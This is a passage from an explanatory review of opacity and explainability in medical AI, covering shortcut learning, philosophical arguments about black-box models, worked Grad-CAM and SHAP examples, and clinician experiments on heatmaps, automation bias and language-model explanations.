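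*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a larger comparison by Kömen and colleagues, who gave 20 pathology models robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. None was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692, but they probably differ in other ways too. The team tried standardising the colours of the slides and correcting the embeddings for the laboratory, but even both together did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

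For chest X-rays, the step from encoding a feature to using it is less well documented in large models than in the small ones. Much will depend on the data that a hospital or company uses to train the final classifier. Suppose a hospital takes its cancer slides from a specialist centre and its healthy slides from its own laboratory. The foundation model's embedding makes slides from the two laboratories easy to tell apart, so the new classifier is likely to use that difference to separate cancer slides from healthy ones. The hospital has then recreated the fault of the early covid-19 detectors, even if the foundation model's developer never saw a cancer label.

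## What makes a model opaque, and whether clinicians need its reasons

A pathologist using such a classifier may be unable to tell whether a cancer score reflects the tissue or the laboratory that stained it. The model is then opaque to her. Models can be opaque for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or state may deliberately keep an algorithm secret. The people who deal with it may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. The opacity may also come from machine learning itself, which works on a scale that nobody can follow.

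Epic's sepsis models illustrate all three kinds of opacity. They are proprietary. If Epic published every weight in the first version, a logistic regression, that version would no longer be secret, but a physician who had never worked with log odds would need a short course to understand the weights. The second version would be unreadable even to a physician with training, because its output comes from a long series of decision trees. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe this last kind of opacity with a thought experiment. If someone stopped such an algorithm partway through a run, no person or group could explain its state at that moment or before it, or predict what would come next.

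Opacity also depends on who needs to understand the model, since a technical explanation that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a nurse. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes the philosopher Carlos Zednik, who suggests that there are many black box problems, one for every stakeholder.

### A readable formula with an unknown meaning

Removing all three forms of opacity can still leave a clinician without the information she needs. Take the smallest possible additive model, with a baseline and one term. Of 1,000 hospital patients with a urinary catheter, 120 develop an infection, and of 1,000 patients without one, 40 do. (The numbers are invented.) If c is 1 for a patient with a catheter and 0 for the others, the model is

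ln(p/(1−p)) = −3.18 + 1.19c,

which gives a risk of 12% with a catheter and 4% without. Anyone can check the sum on paper.

The same formula fits two quite different hospitals. In one, bacteria enter through the catheters and cause the extra infections, so doing without catheters would reduce infections in the first group from 120 to 40. In the other, catheters are harmless, but nurses insert them mostly in frail patients. Frail patients have a 13% risk of infection and the others 3%. Frail patients make up 90% of those with a catheter and 10% of those without, so the two risks are

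0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 3% = 12%

0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 3% = 4%.

In this second hospital, avoiding catheters would prevent no infections. Frailty is a confounder there, and nobody could discover that from the formula, because frailty isn't in it. In either hospital, a nurse can use the model to decide which patients to watch, but needs evidence from outside the model to decide whether to remove a catheter.

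Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls this kind of gap link uncertainty, meaning a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. She contrasts link uncertainty with opacity, so it is not a fourth form to add to Burrell's list. She argues that link uncertainty, rather than the black box, is the main obstacle to understanding a disease through a model.

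Sullivan supports this by comparing equally opaque neural networks. Deep Patient predicts a wide range of future diseases from medical records, but it had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of the tests did not distinguish the patients who would develop it. Sullivan concludes that the model's predictions partly reflect doctors' decisions to test, and that its success with other diseases therefore explains little about why people get them. She contrasts it with a network that classifies photographs of moles. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how melanomas look, so she thinks this network can add to their understanding even though nobody can follow its computation.

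The melanoma case is less secure than this suggests, because a network that classifies moles can respond to a surgeon's skin markings. Dermatologists know that a mole's appearance is evidence of cancer, but that doesn't tell them whether a given score depends on the mole or on the ink. To apply their knowledge, they need to know which features the model uses, and they can't get that information from an opaque model. Sullivan seems to allow for this need in a later text, where she calls opacity largely an external problem of connecting the model to its target and says that the higher-level features a model relies on are what matter.

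In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) reports that Sullivan's view of link uncertainty is widely shared, but questions it. Jensen treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without giving the mechanism behind them. For a bedside decision, this classification matters less than whether the regularity will hold under the treatment the clinician is considering.

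### The argument that opacity prevents questioning

Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, compare a model with a consulted specialist. When a specialist justifies her advice, colleagues and patients can examine her reasons and sometimes find the advice inadequate. If a model gives only a decision, they have no reasons to examine. The paper adds that a transparent model at least gives people a chance to notice errors and biases, which are hard to detect in an opaque one.

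According to this argument, a clinician can contest a recommendation only if she has grounds for thinking it wrong for her patient. When the recommendation comes from a shortcut, those grounds lie in the information the model used. If the model is opaque, she can't see that information, so she can't contest the recommendation.

The asthma case looks like a counterexample. A doctor who knows from her medical training that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can refuse to send an asthmatic patient home, whatever the score and without knowing how the model produced it.

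But suppose the score for this patient is 4%. That may be right if the model already counts asthma as raising the risk and the patient's youth and good kidneys outweigh it. Or the model may count asthma as lowering the risk. In the invented example used earlier, the asthma term fitted to the records was −0.41, when the correct term for risk at home was +1.26. Correcting it adds 1.67 to the log odds and raises the score from 4% to 18%. The doctor knows enough about asthma to suspect the score, but she can't tell whether it is wrong, or by how much, without knowing how the model handled asthma.

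A clinician can contest a score without seeing inside the model, but she may contest good scores as well as bad ones. She also has to suspect a problem first, and she has no reason to if the score for an asthmatic is only slightly too low or the shortcut is a scanner setting.

Clinicians can also have reason to doubt a score without knowing what the model used. A radiologist can look at the X-ray herself and see that there is no air around the lung, though the score is then redundant for that patient. A hospital can read that the first Epic model ranked patients no better than chance before treatment began, and treat all its alarms with suspicion, but it still won't know whether a particular alarm is correct. The argument that clinicians need the model's reasons is strongest when a doctor has to act before she can get independent evidence and the score looks plausible. The emergency physician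 with the sepsis score of 40 is close to that position, because the decision to start antibiotics can't wait for blood cultures.

By definition, an opaque model doesn't show what it used to the person to whom it is opaque, but someone else may be able to find out. DeGrave and colleagues discovered that their covid-19 networks responded to corner markers by swapping the markers, without following the computation. A physician on a night shift can't do that. Even if the sepsis score came with a note that a lactate order had raised it, she would still have to find out who ordered the test and why, which may be a harder question.

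### Whether proof of reliability is enough

Many philosophers and doctors think this asks too much of a model. Alex John London made a well-known case for that view in 2019. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise it, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and after half a century of using lithium, nobody is certain why it stabilises mood. Patients, he argues, care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain why. London calls it "simply a lethal prejudice" to prefer a less accurate model because it is simpler, with no assurance that patients gain something in return.

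Medical history gives this some support. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong, and acting on a plausible reason had done more harm than having no reason would have.

Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if processes outside the algorithm show that it is reliable, without anyone having to examine its inner workings. They also argue against trying to make black boxes readable, because the method that does so is another algorithm, and a doctor would still need some reason to believe that it represents the first one faithfully. This is a serious objection to explaining a neural network with a separate program, but it has less force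 against a model like the GA2M for pneumonia, because the graphs that experts read are the model itself.

Their conclusion is more modest than London's. Reliability justifies belief, they write, but to be justified in acting, a doctor needs both reliability and deliberation about what is desirable for the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find parts of the case compelling but still see reasons for fear, and discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action. In practice the two are hard to separate. Whoever sets the threshold for a sepsis alarm has already decided how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a case, and a doctor who treats the alarm as a statement of fact adopts that decision without knowing it.

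#### The comparison with lithium

A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but she knows the diagnosis that justifies prescribing it to this patient. She can look up who took part in the trials and how many of them improved, and judge whether her patient resembles them. With an opaque model, she may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation, so she can't judge whether an unusual feature of the case makes the recommendation unreliable.

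A larger difference is the kind of evidence. In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the drug, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, even in characteristics that nobody has measured. A difference in outcomes that is too large to be luck must therefore come from the drug, which is why ignorance of the mechanism is tolerable. Validation on past records shows that a model's outputs match the recorded labels, but it does not compare randomised groups. As the pneumonia case showed, a model can match the labels well and still be dangerous to follow.

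Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the equivalent of a drug trial, a randomised trial in which only some care-givers have access to the model. Such a trial could reveal the asthma problem without anyone understanding it. In the earlier example, with 1,000 asthmatics and 9,000 other pneumonia patients, sending the asthmatics home would raise total deaths from 1,065 to 1,290. A trial with 10,000 patients in each group would almost certainly detect that increase. With 1,000 in each group, the expected totals would be about 107 and 129 deaths, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the model's benefit to other patients outweighed the harm to asthmatics, the overall result would be favourable however large the trial. Somebody would have to think of looking at asthmatics separately, and knowing what the model relies on would help them do so.

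A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, whereas the correlations a model relies on can change with the testing routine or the scanner. A successful trial is therefore evidence that the model works in the setting where the trial took place, and hospitals would have to keep checking it afterwards.

London's analogy is therefore sound for a model that has been tested in trials, as drugs are, but much weaker for one whose predictions have only been shown to match old records.

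#### Shared decisions and simpler models

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts two views of when a clinician may use an opaque model's output. The Validation View is that she may use it if the device has met the standards that apply to drugs and other medical devices. The Explanation View is that she must also have an explanation of why the model produced that output. Holm accepts that validation alone may sometimes be enough, but argues that it is not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

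He takes an example from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque model ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the side effects. She asks why this is better than the alternatives. Her doctor can answer only that the model is very accurate, which isn't enough for her to make an informed choice.

The example makes a good case that the patient needs reasons, but a weaker one that the model has to supply them. If studies had compared survival after each operation in women like her, the doctor could use them to explain the recommendation without knowing how the model reached it. If there were no such studies, a list of the inputs that influenced the ranking would hardly justify the operation. Hatherley and colleagues similarly distinguish an explanation, which describes how a judgement came about, from a justification, which gives reasons to think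 it a good one. They complain that research on explainable AI usually neglects justification. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) examine the main arguments in the debate and point out that the form of an explanation also varies with the data and the setting. It may be a highlighted passage of text, for example, or a table of measurements, but neither would tell the woman with breast cancer why she should have the operation.

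The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that doctors don't necessarily have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. Hatherley and colleagues report that she argued in 2019 that simpler models can match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as medical data often do. She holds that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions until someone has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. The pneumonia results fit her view, since the GA2M did slightly better than the much less readable random forests. The evidence is thinner for images, though she and Joanna Radin cite several studies in which developers made networks more interpretable with little loss of accuracy. But the question about catheters remains even with a readable model, because someone with medical knowledge still has to work out what a suspicious term means once it is visible.

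Hatherley and colleagues accept that making a model readable may make it less accurate, but argue that the trade-off can be worthwhile. Better predictions don't automatically lead to better care, because the benefit depends on what clinicians do with them. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then examine themselves, and it didn't have to be very accurate for that. Hatherley and colleagues add that a black box's accuracy helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. This gives developers a reason to respect doctors' preferences, whether or not those preferences are right. It doesn't establish that patients do better with readable models, and Hatherley and colleagues claim only that patients may do better in some cases.

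### When the model and the clinician differ

Opacity matters most when a doctor and a model come to different conclusions. Grote and Berens treated this in 2020 as a form of peer disagreement, which philosophers usually discuss as a disagreement between two people with similar evidence and ability. Some philosophers think each person should move towards the other's opinion, while others think a person may sometimes stand firm. Two doctors would normally start by exchanging reasons. They might find that one had missed a rash or misread a chart, and this would often resolve the disagreement. A doctor can't exchange reasons with a model that gives only a score.

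She can still ask how much the score should change her mind. Suppose a sepsis alarm goes off for 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it. An alarm is then six times as likely in a patient who has sepsis. After examining a patient, the physician puts the chance of sepsis at 5%, and then the alarm goes off. If it brings new information, she should multiply her odds by six:

(0.05 / 0.95) × 6 = 0.316,

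which is a probability of 24%. But if the alarm went off only because she had ordered a blood test as a precaution, it tells her nothing new and the probability is still 5%. If it reflects the patient's age, which she has already taken into account, the answer is somewhere in between. The published accuracy of the alarm is the same in all these cases. She doesn't know how far to move because she doesn't know how much of the model's evidence she has already counted.

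The absence of an alarm should influence her less. If she thinks the chance of sepsis is 50% and no alarm goes off, her odds should be multiplied by 0.4/0.9. That lowers the probability to 31%, even if the lack of an alarm is entirely new information, which is probably still too high to withhold antibiotics.

A hospital could reduce the uncertainty without finding out how the model works. Doctors would record their own estimate of the risk of sepsis before seeing the model's score. The hospital would later check how many patients had sepsis among those whom doctors had put at about 5% but the model had flagged. If 15% of them did, a physician in the same situation would know roughly how far to raise their estimate. This is a good defence of the view that reliability is enough, provided that reliability is measured in cases where doctors and the model disagree. The figure would still be an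 average, and it could hide a rare group of patients for whom the model is badly wrong.

Sometimes a doctor's recommendation differs from a model's because they are based on different goals, and this can happen without a factual error in either. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends the chemotherapy likely to prolong life the most, for a patient who would prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. To recognise the mismatch, the doctor needs to know which outcome the developers trained the model to predict, which they can tell her in a sentence. She doesn't need to follow the model's computation. Telling doctors the predicted outcome would also have warned them about the programme that used cost as a stand-in for need.

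Without any of this information, doctors are likely to rely on habit. Some will show automation bias, accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. Others will show algorithm aversion, rejecting a system's advice even when following it would give better results. According to the research that Hatherley and colleagues cite, aversion is most common among experts, among people who have seen the system make a mistake, and when the system seems opaque. An experienced physician who remembers last week's false alarm from a system she finds opaque meets all three conditions. She may well be right to ignore the next alarm, but her memory of the last one is poor evidence about whether the new one is false. If time allows, she would do better to examine the patient again or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the score.

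## Whether explanations reveal a model's errors to clinicians

Developers often respond to opacity by adding a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) express the usual hope that physicians will use explanations to check predictions against medical knowledge and notice when a model relies on an artefact. For an image, the explanation is usually a heatmap, and for a table of measurements it is a list of scores. Language models can also write reasons in sentences.

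### How software produces a heatmap

Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, works on the last filtering layer of a convolutional network. This layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the value of map k in row i and column j, and let y be the network's score for a disease such as pneumonia. The software works out how much y would change if each value in map k rose slightly, then averages over the Z cells of the map:

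αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It multiplies each map by its weight αₖ, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

Hᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ).

Finally, it stretches the grid H to the size of the image and colours it, usually with red for the highest values.

Suppose one map responds to cloudy patches and has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 in a cell over the right lung. Another responds to the metal marker in the corner and has a weight of 1 and a value of 3 there. Multiplying weight by value gives a heat of 2 over the lung and 3 in the corner. A radiologist who saw the bright corner would have good reason to distrust the score.

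Shortcuts are often harder to see than this. If the heat covers the top of the lung in a patient with a suspected pneumothorax, the network may have responded to the escaped air or to the chest drain that treats it. The heatmap would look the same in both cases, because it shows only the location of the pattern the network responded to. The location is also imprecise. A network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels typically ends with a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so on an X-ray 35 cm wide each cell is about 5 cm across.

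Some cues have no particular location. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of a chest X-ray, so if a network relied on the hospital's style, its heatmap might highlight almost any region, including the lungs. The heatmap formula also sets negative totals to zero, which hides whatever lowers the score. If a network wrongly treats a feature as evidence against a disease, the standard heatmap for that disease leaves the feature blank.

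### Attribution scores for an asthmatic patient

For models that use a list of measurements, developers often calculate SHAP values, which adapt a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts from the model's average output and reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, recording how far each one moves the prediction. The size of each step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With n inputs, the value for input i is

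φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs. In the version used here, v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the rest come from randomly chosen training patients. With the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data there are about 35 trillion such sets, so in practice software uses sampling or exploits the structure of the model.

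Take the invented hospital from earlier, with 1,000 asthmatics whose recorded death rate is 7.5% and 9,000 other pneumonia patients whose rate is 11%. Suppose a fifth of each group is over 80, and a model with only two inputs gives these risks:

| | Over 80 | 80 or younger |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 13.5% | 6% |
| No asthma | 23% | 8% |

The average prediction is 10.65%. For a 50-year-old woman with asthma, revealing her asthma first lowers the prediction to 7.5%, and revealing her age then lowers it to 6%. In the other order, age lowers it to 7.8% and asthma then lowers it to 6%. Asthma therefore contributes −3.15 points in one order and −1.8 in the other, and its SHAP value is the average of the two, −2.475. The SHAP value for age is −2.175. Together, the two values account for the whole difference between 10.65% and 6%.

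This attribution is correct and more useful than the score alone. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can see that the model treats it as protective. But she can't learn why from the list, because intensive care is not among the inputs. She has to supply the explanation herself, as the doctors on the original pneumonia project did.

The doctor also cannot correct the prediction by removing asthma's contribution. Adding back the 2.475 points gives a risk of about 8.5%, still below the hospital's 10% threshold, so the patient would still go home, although the average risk for asthmatics at home in this example is 30%. The SHAP value measures how much the model's output depends on asthma, but the doctor needs to know what would happen to an asthmatic patient without intensive care.

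The warning also depends on asthma's SHAP value having the wrong sign. In the earlier variant, where doctors sent only 70% of asthmatics to intensive care, asthma would have a small positive SHAP value. The doctor would expect a positive value, so she would have no reason to doubt the score.

Attribution is better suited to the emergency physician's problem of counting a patient's age twice, because she needs to know something about the model, namely how much of his sepsis score comes from age. A SHAP value could help her, although it would depend on which patients the software used for comparison.

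### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can test an explanation method by training a model with a known fault and checking whether the explanations expose it. A more basic test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and others replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, as they should, but some other methods still produced much the same picture because they were partly tracing the edges in the image.

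Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, which includes heatmaps; concept activation, which measures a model's response to a concept that the user names; and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. None was effective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, and all did especially poorly on invisible artefacts such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also highlight an artefact that the model did not rely on. A clinician might therefore trust a faulty model or reject a sound one.

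A reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation. Its subtitle suggests that some may detect unknown spurious correlations after all. The disagreement is partly about who has to detect them. A researcher who has both a faulty and a sound model can use a measurable difference between their explanations, but a clinician with one model and one patient has no faultless version for comparison.

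Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had already argued against relying on explanations at the bedside in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heatmap highlights an area, but the clinician has to decide what the model used there and whether it was a good reason for the prediction. People tend to assume that the model used the same features they would have. Ghassemi and her co-authors thought explanations could help developers audit a model, but recommended basing trust on thorough validation instead of explanations of individual predictions.

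An audit of skin-cancer classifiers two years later supports the distinction. Alex DeGrave and others used a generative model to alter photographs of moles until a classifier rated them more benign or more malignant (*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, 2023). Dermatologists compared the versions and recorded what had changed. The classifiers responded to the mole's pigmentation, a legitimate sign, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance.

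Altered images overcome a weakness of heatmaps because the dermatologist can see which property changed, even when it affects the whole picture. But the audit needed specialists, a purpose-built generator and many images. A doctor seeing one patient could use the audit's results but could hardly carry it out herself.

### The biased-model experiment

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps help clinicians recognise a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023 they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and 457 completed at least one case. Each case described a real patient with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia,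 heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

Each clinician was to see nine cases. The first two came without a model's prediction, to give a baseline. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The clinicians were randomised so that 226 also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone. In the ninth case, according to the medical news site MDedge, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague.

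The investigators chose the shortcuts that the biased models used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another that associated being overweight with heart failure and produced heatmaps highlighting body fat. The heatmaps pointed to the faults, so clinicians had a reasonable chance to notice them.

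| Help from the model | Accuracy | Change from baseline in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance almost four times as much as the standard ones helped it. With heatmaps, clinicians recovered 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps could therefore have offset more than half the harm or made it slightly worse. The study does establish that clinicians did substantially worse with a biased model than with no model, even when a heatmap pointed to the irrelevant feature.

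One likely reason is that a clinician has to take several steps to get from the picture to the right conclusion. If the heatmap highlights body fat, she has to recognise the fat, infer that the model has associated weight with heart failure, decide to ignore the score, and then still make the diagnosis. Some of the planted associations also sound medically reasonable. Older people do get pneumonia more often, for example, so the model's error was that it relied too heavily on age.

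The experiment has clear limits. Participants read descriptions of patients they could not re-examine or observe overnight, and their mistakes harmed no one. They had no time to learn a particular model's tendencies. Half of the predictions came from biased models, which would be an unusually high proportion in a hospital. The only explanations were heatmaps. A sentence stating that the model raises its estimate of pneumonia risk for everyone over 80 might have worked better, though someone would first have had to discover the fault.

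### Later evidence on heatmaps and automation bias

Clinicians can follow bad advice even when they have the skill to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment tested trust in a supposed algorithm whose early successes were planned, so the size of the effect in ordinary practice is uncertain.

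AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues with more encouraging results. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without help, then with a model's advice, and then with its advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The investigators secretly moved 30% of the model's recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. When the radiologists saw this false advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (18%) with them.

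This result does not necessarily contradict that of Jabbour and colleagues, because the two studies tested different kinds of error. Pesapane and colleagues changed the recommendation after the model had produced it. The heatmap presumably still matched the original prediction, so a careful reader might have noticed that it did not fit the altered advice. When a model relies on a shortcut, the same faulty computation produces both the heatmap and the score, so the two can agree. The heatmap condition also came last, after the readers had seen the same examinations twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

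Seeing the advice second gave these radiologists little protection. When their first judgement was correct and the advice was false, they switched to match the advice in 34% of readings, or 17% with heatmaps. Requiring doctors to decide first therefore creates a record of their independent opinion, but they may still abandon it.

Where a model is mostly sound, heatmaps have had small or uncertain benefits. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 points more accurately with heatmaps than with predictions alone. They were better at both following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports a smaller benefit among 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy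 rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the second increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

Physicians' enthusiasm for explanations is a poor guide to whether explanations help them notice a model's errors. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. They found that 88% considered it important for a model to explain its diagnosis, but half trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The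 study contrasts this result with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on a model's advice. Specialists working on familiar images may therefore be less prone to overreliance.

### Explanations in words

A written explanation can name a feature that a heatmap only highlights, but it can also persuade the reader. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared the two with 85 doctors and medical students, who each analysed 80 chest X-rays. They received written explanations, heatmaps, both or neither. Written explanations alone led to overreliance, while the combination was the most useful. Explanations did harm when their quality didn't match the quality of the advice, for example when a correct diagnosis came with mostly incorrect reasons.

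Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. A neural network diagnosed each case, and participants saw its prediction either alone or with a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text. The public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The network was right in ten of each person's twelve cases.

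| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the network was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations gave the best overall result because the network was right so often. If the effects stayed the same, a network would have to be right in about 58% of cases for written explanations to beat bare predictions:

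4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), so p = 6.5/11.3 ≈ 0.58.

Explanations add a gain of 4.8 when the network is right and a loss of 6.5 when it is wrong, so they help on balance only if it is right more than about 58% of the time. In a group of patients for whom a shortcut has stopped working, the network's accuracy could easily fall below that level, and the explanations would then make matters worse.

GPT-4V could not have exposed such a shortcut because it wrote justifications for diagnoses made by a separate network, with no record of how that network had reached them. When the network misclassified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's asymmetry, colour and border as signs of cancer. It rarely invented features, but it presented ambiguous ones as evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

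The physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease without a list of options. Their accuracy rose from 11.5% to about 33% with the network's help, and wrong predictions did little to lower it. Xu and colleagues attribute this resilience to expertise, and a comparison with 320 medical students, who deferred more to the network, supports this explanation. But the physicians' initial accuracy was so low that wrong advice could not reduce it much, since a doctor who exchanges one wrong diagnosis for another scores the same. When physicians saw the network's suggestion before deciding, written explanations were also associated with the largest increase, 19 percentage points, in the share who were right only when the network was right.

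The study has since appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians improved by 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with predictions alone, but the difference was not significant. Written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to seek a second opinion.

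A trial with radiologists found a larger benefit. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with justifications, or a step-by-step argument. Accuracy with the step-by-step argument was 12.2 points higher than with no advice and 7.2 points higher than with the brief answer.

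The explanation may not account for all of the 7.2-point advantage, because GPT-4's own diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases when it wrote out the steps and 75% when it answered briefly. That difference could account for up to 5 of the points. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the brief answer was 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9. Still, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the group with step-by-step reasons was more likely to follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice most often, perhaps because they stopped considering anything outside the list.

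This result may differ from the harm in other experiments because an argument is useful if it directs the reader to evidence she can check, even if it describes the model's computation poorly. A radiologist can look for a mass behind the right eye if the argument mentions one, but a member of the public can't check whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter. Checking the stated evidence won't, however, reveal a cue that the argument leaves out.

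### Answering image questions without the image

Language models that accept images can get a diagnosis right without using the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. When they removed the images and kept the text, GPT-5's accuracy on the *JAMA* cases fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%.

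A good doctor can sometimes make a diagnosis from a patient's history, so that result is not alarming by itself. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Model | All NEJM cases, with image | Without image | 175 selected cases, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
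| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored so low without images because it usually declined to answer, which is the safest response to a missing scan. The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly on the full set of cases whether or not it was given the images.

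The other models may have memorised some questions, many of which are online, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in quizzes. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, exactly chance. A model that had simply memorised the right diagnosis would easily have found it among irrelevant alternatives, so GPT-5 was probably relying partly on the familiar set of options. With images, the same change made the questions easier, and accuracy rose to 90.9%. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, but did not lower its accuracy with them.

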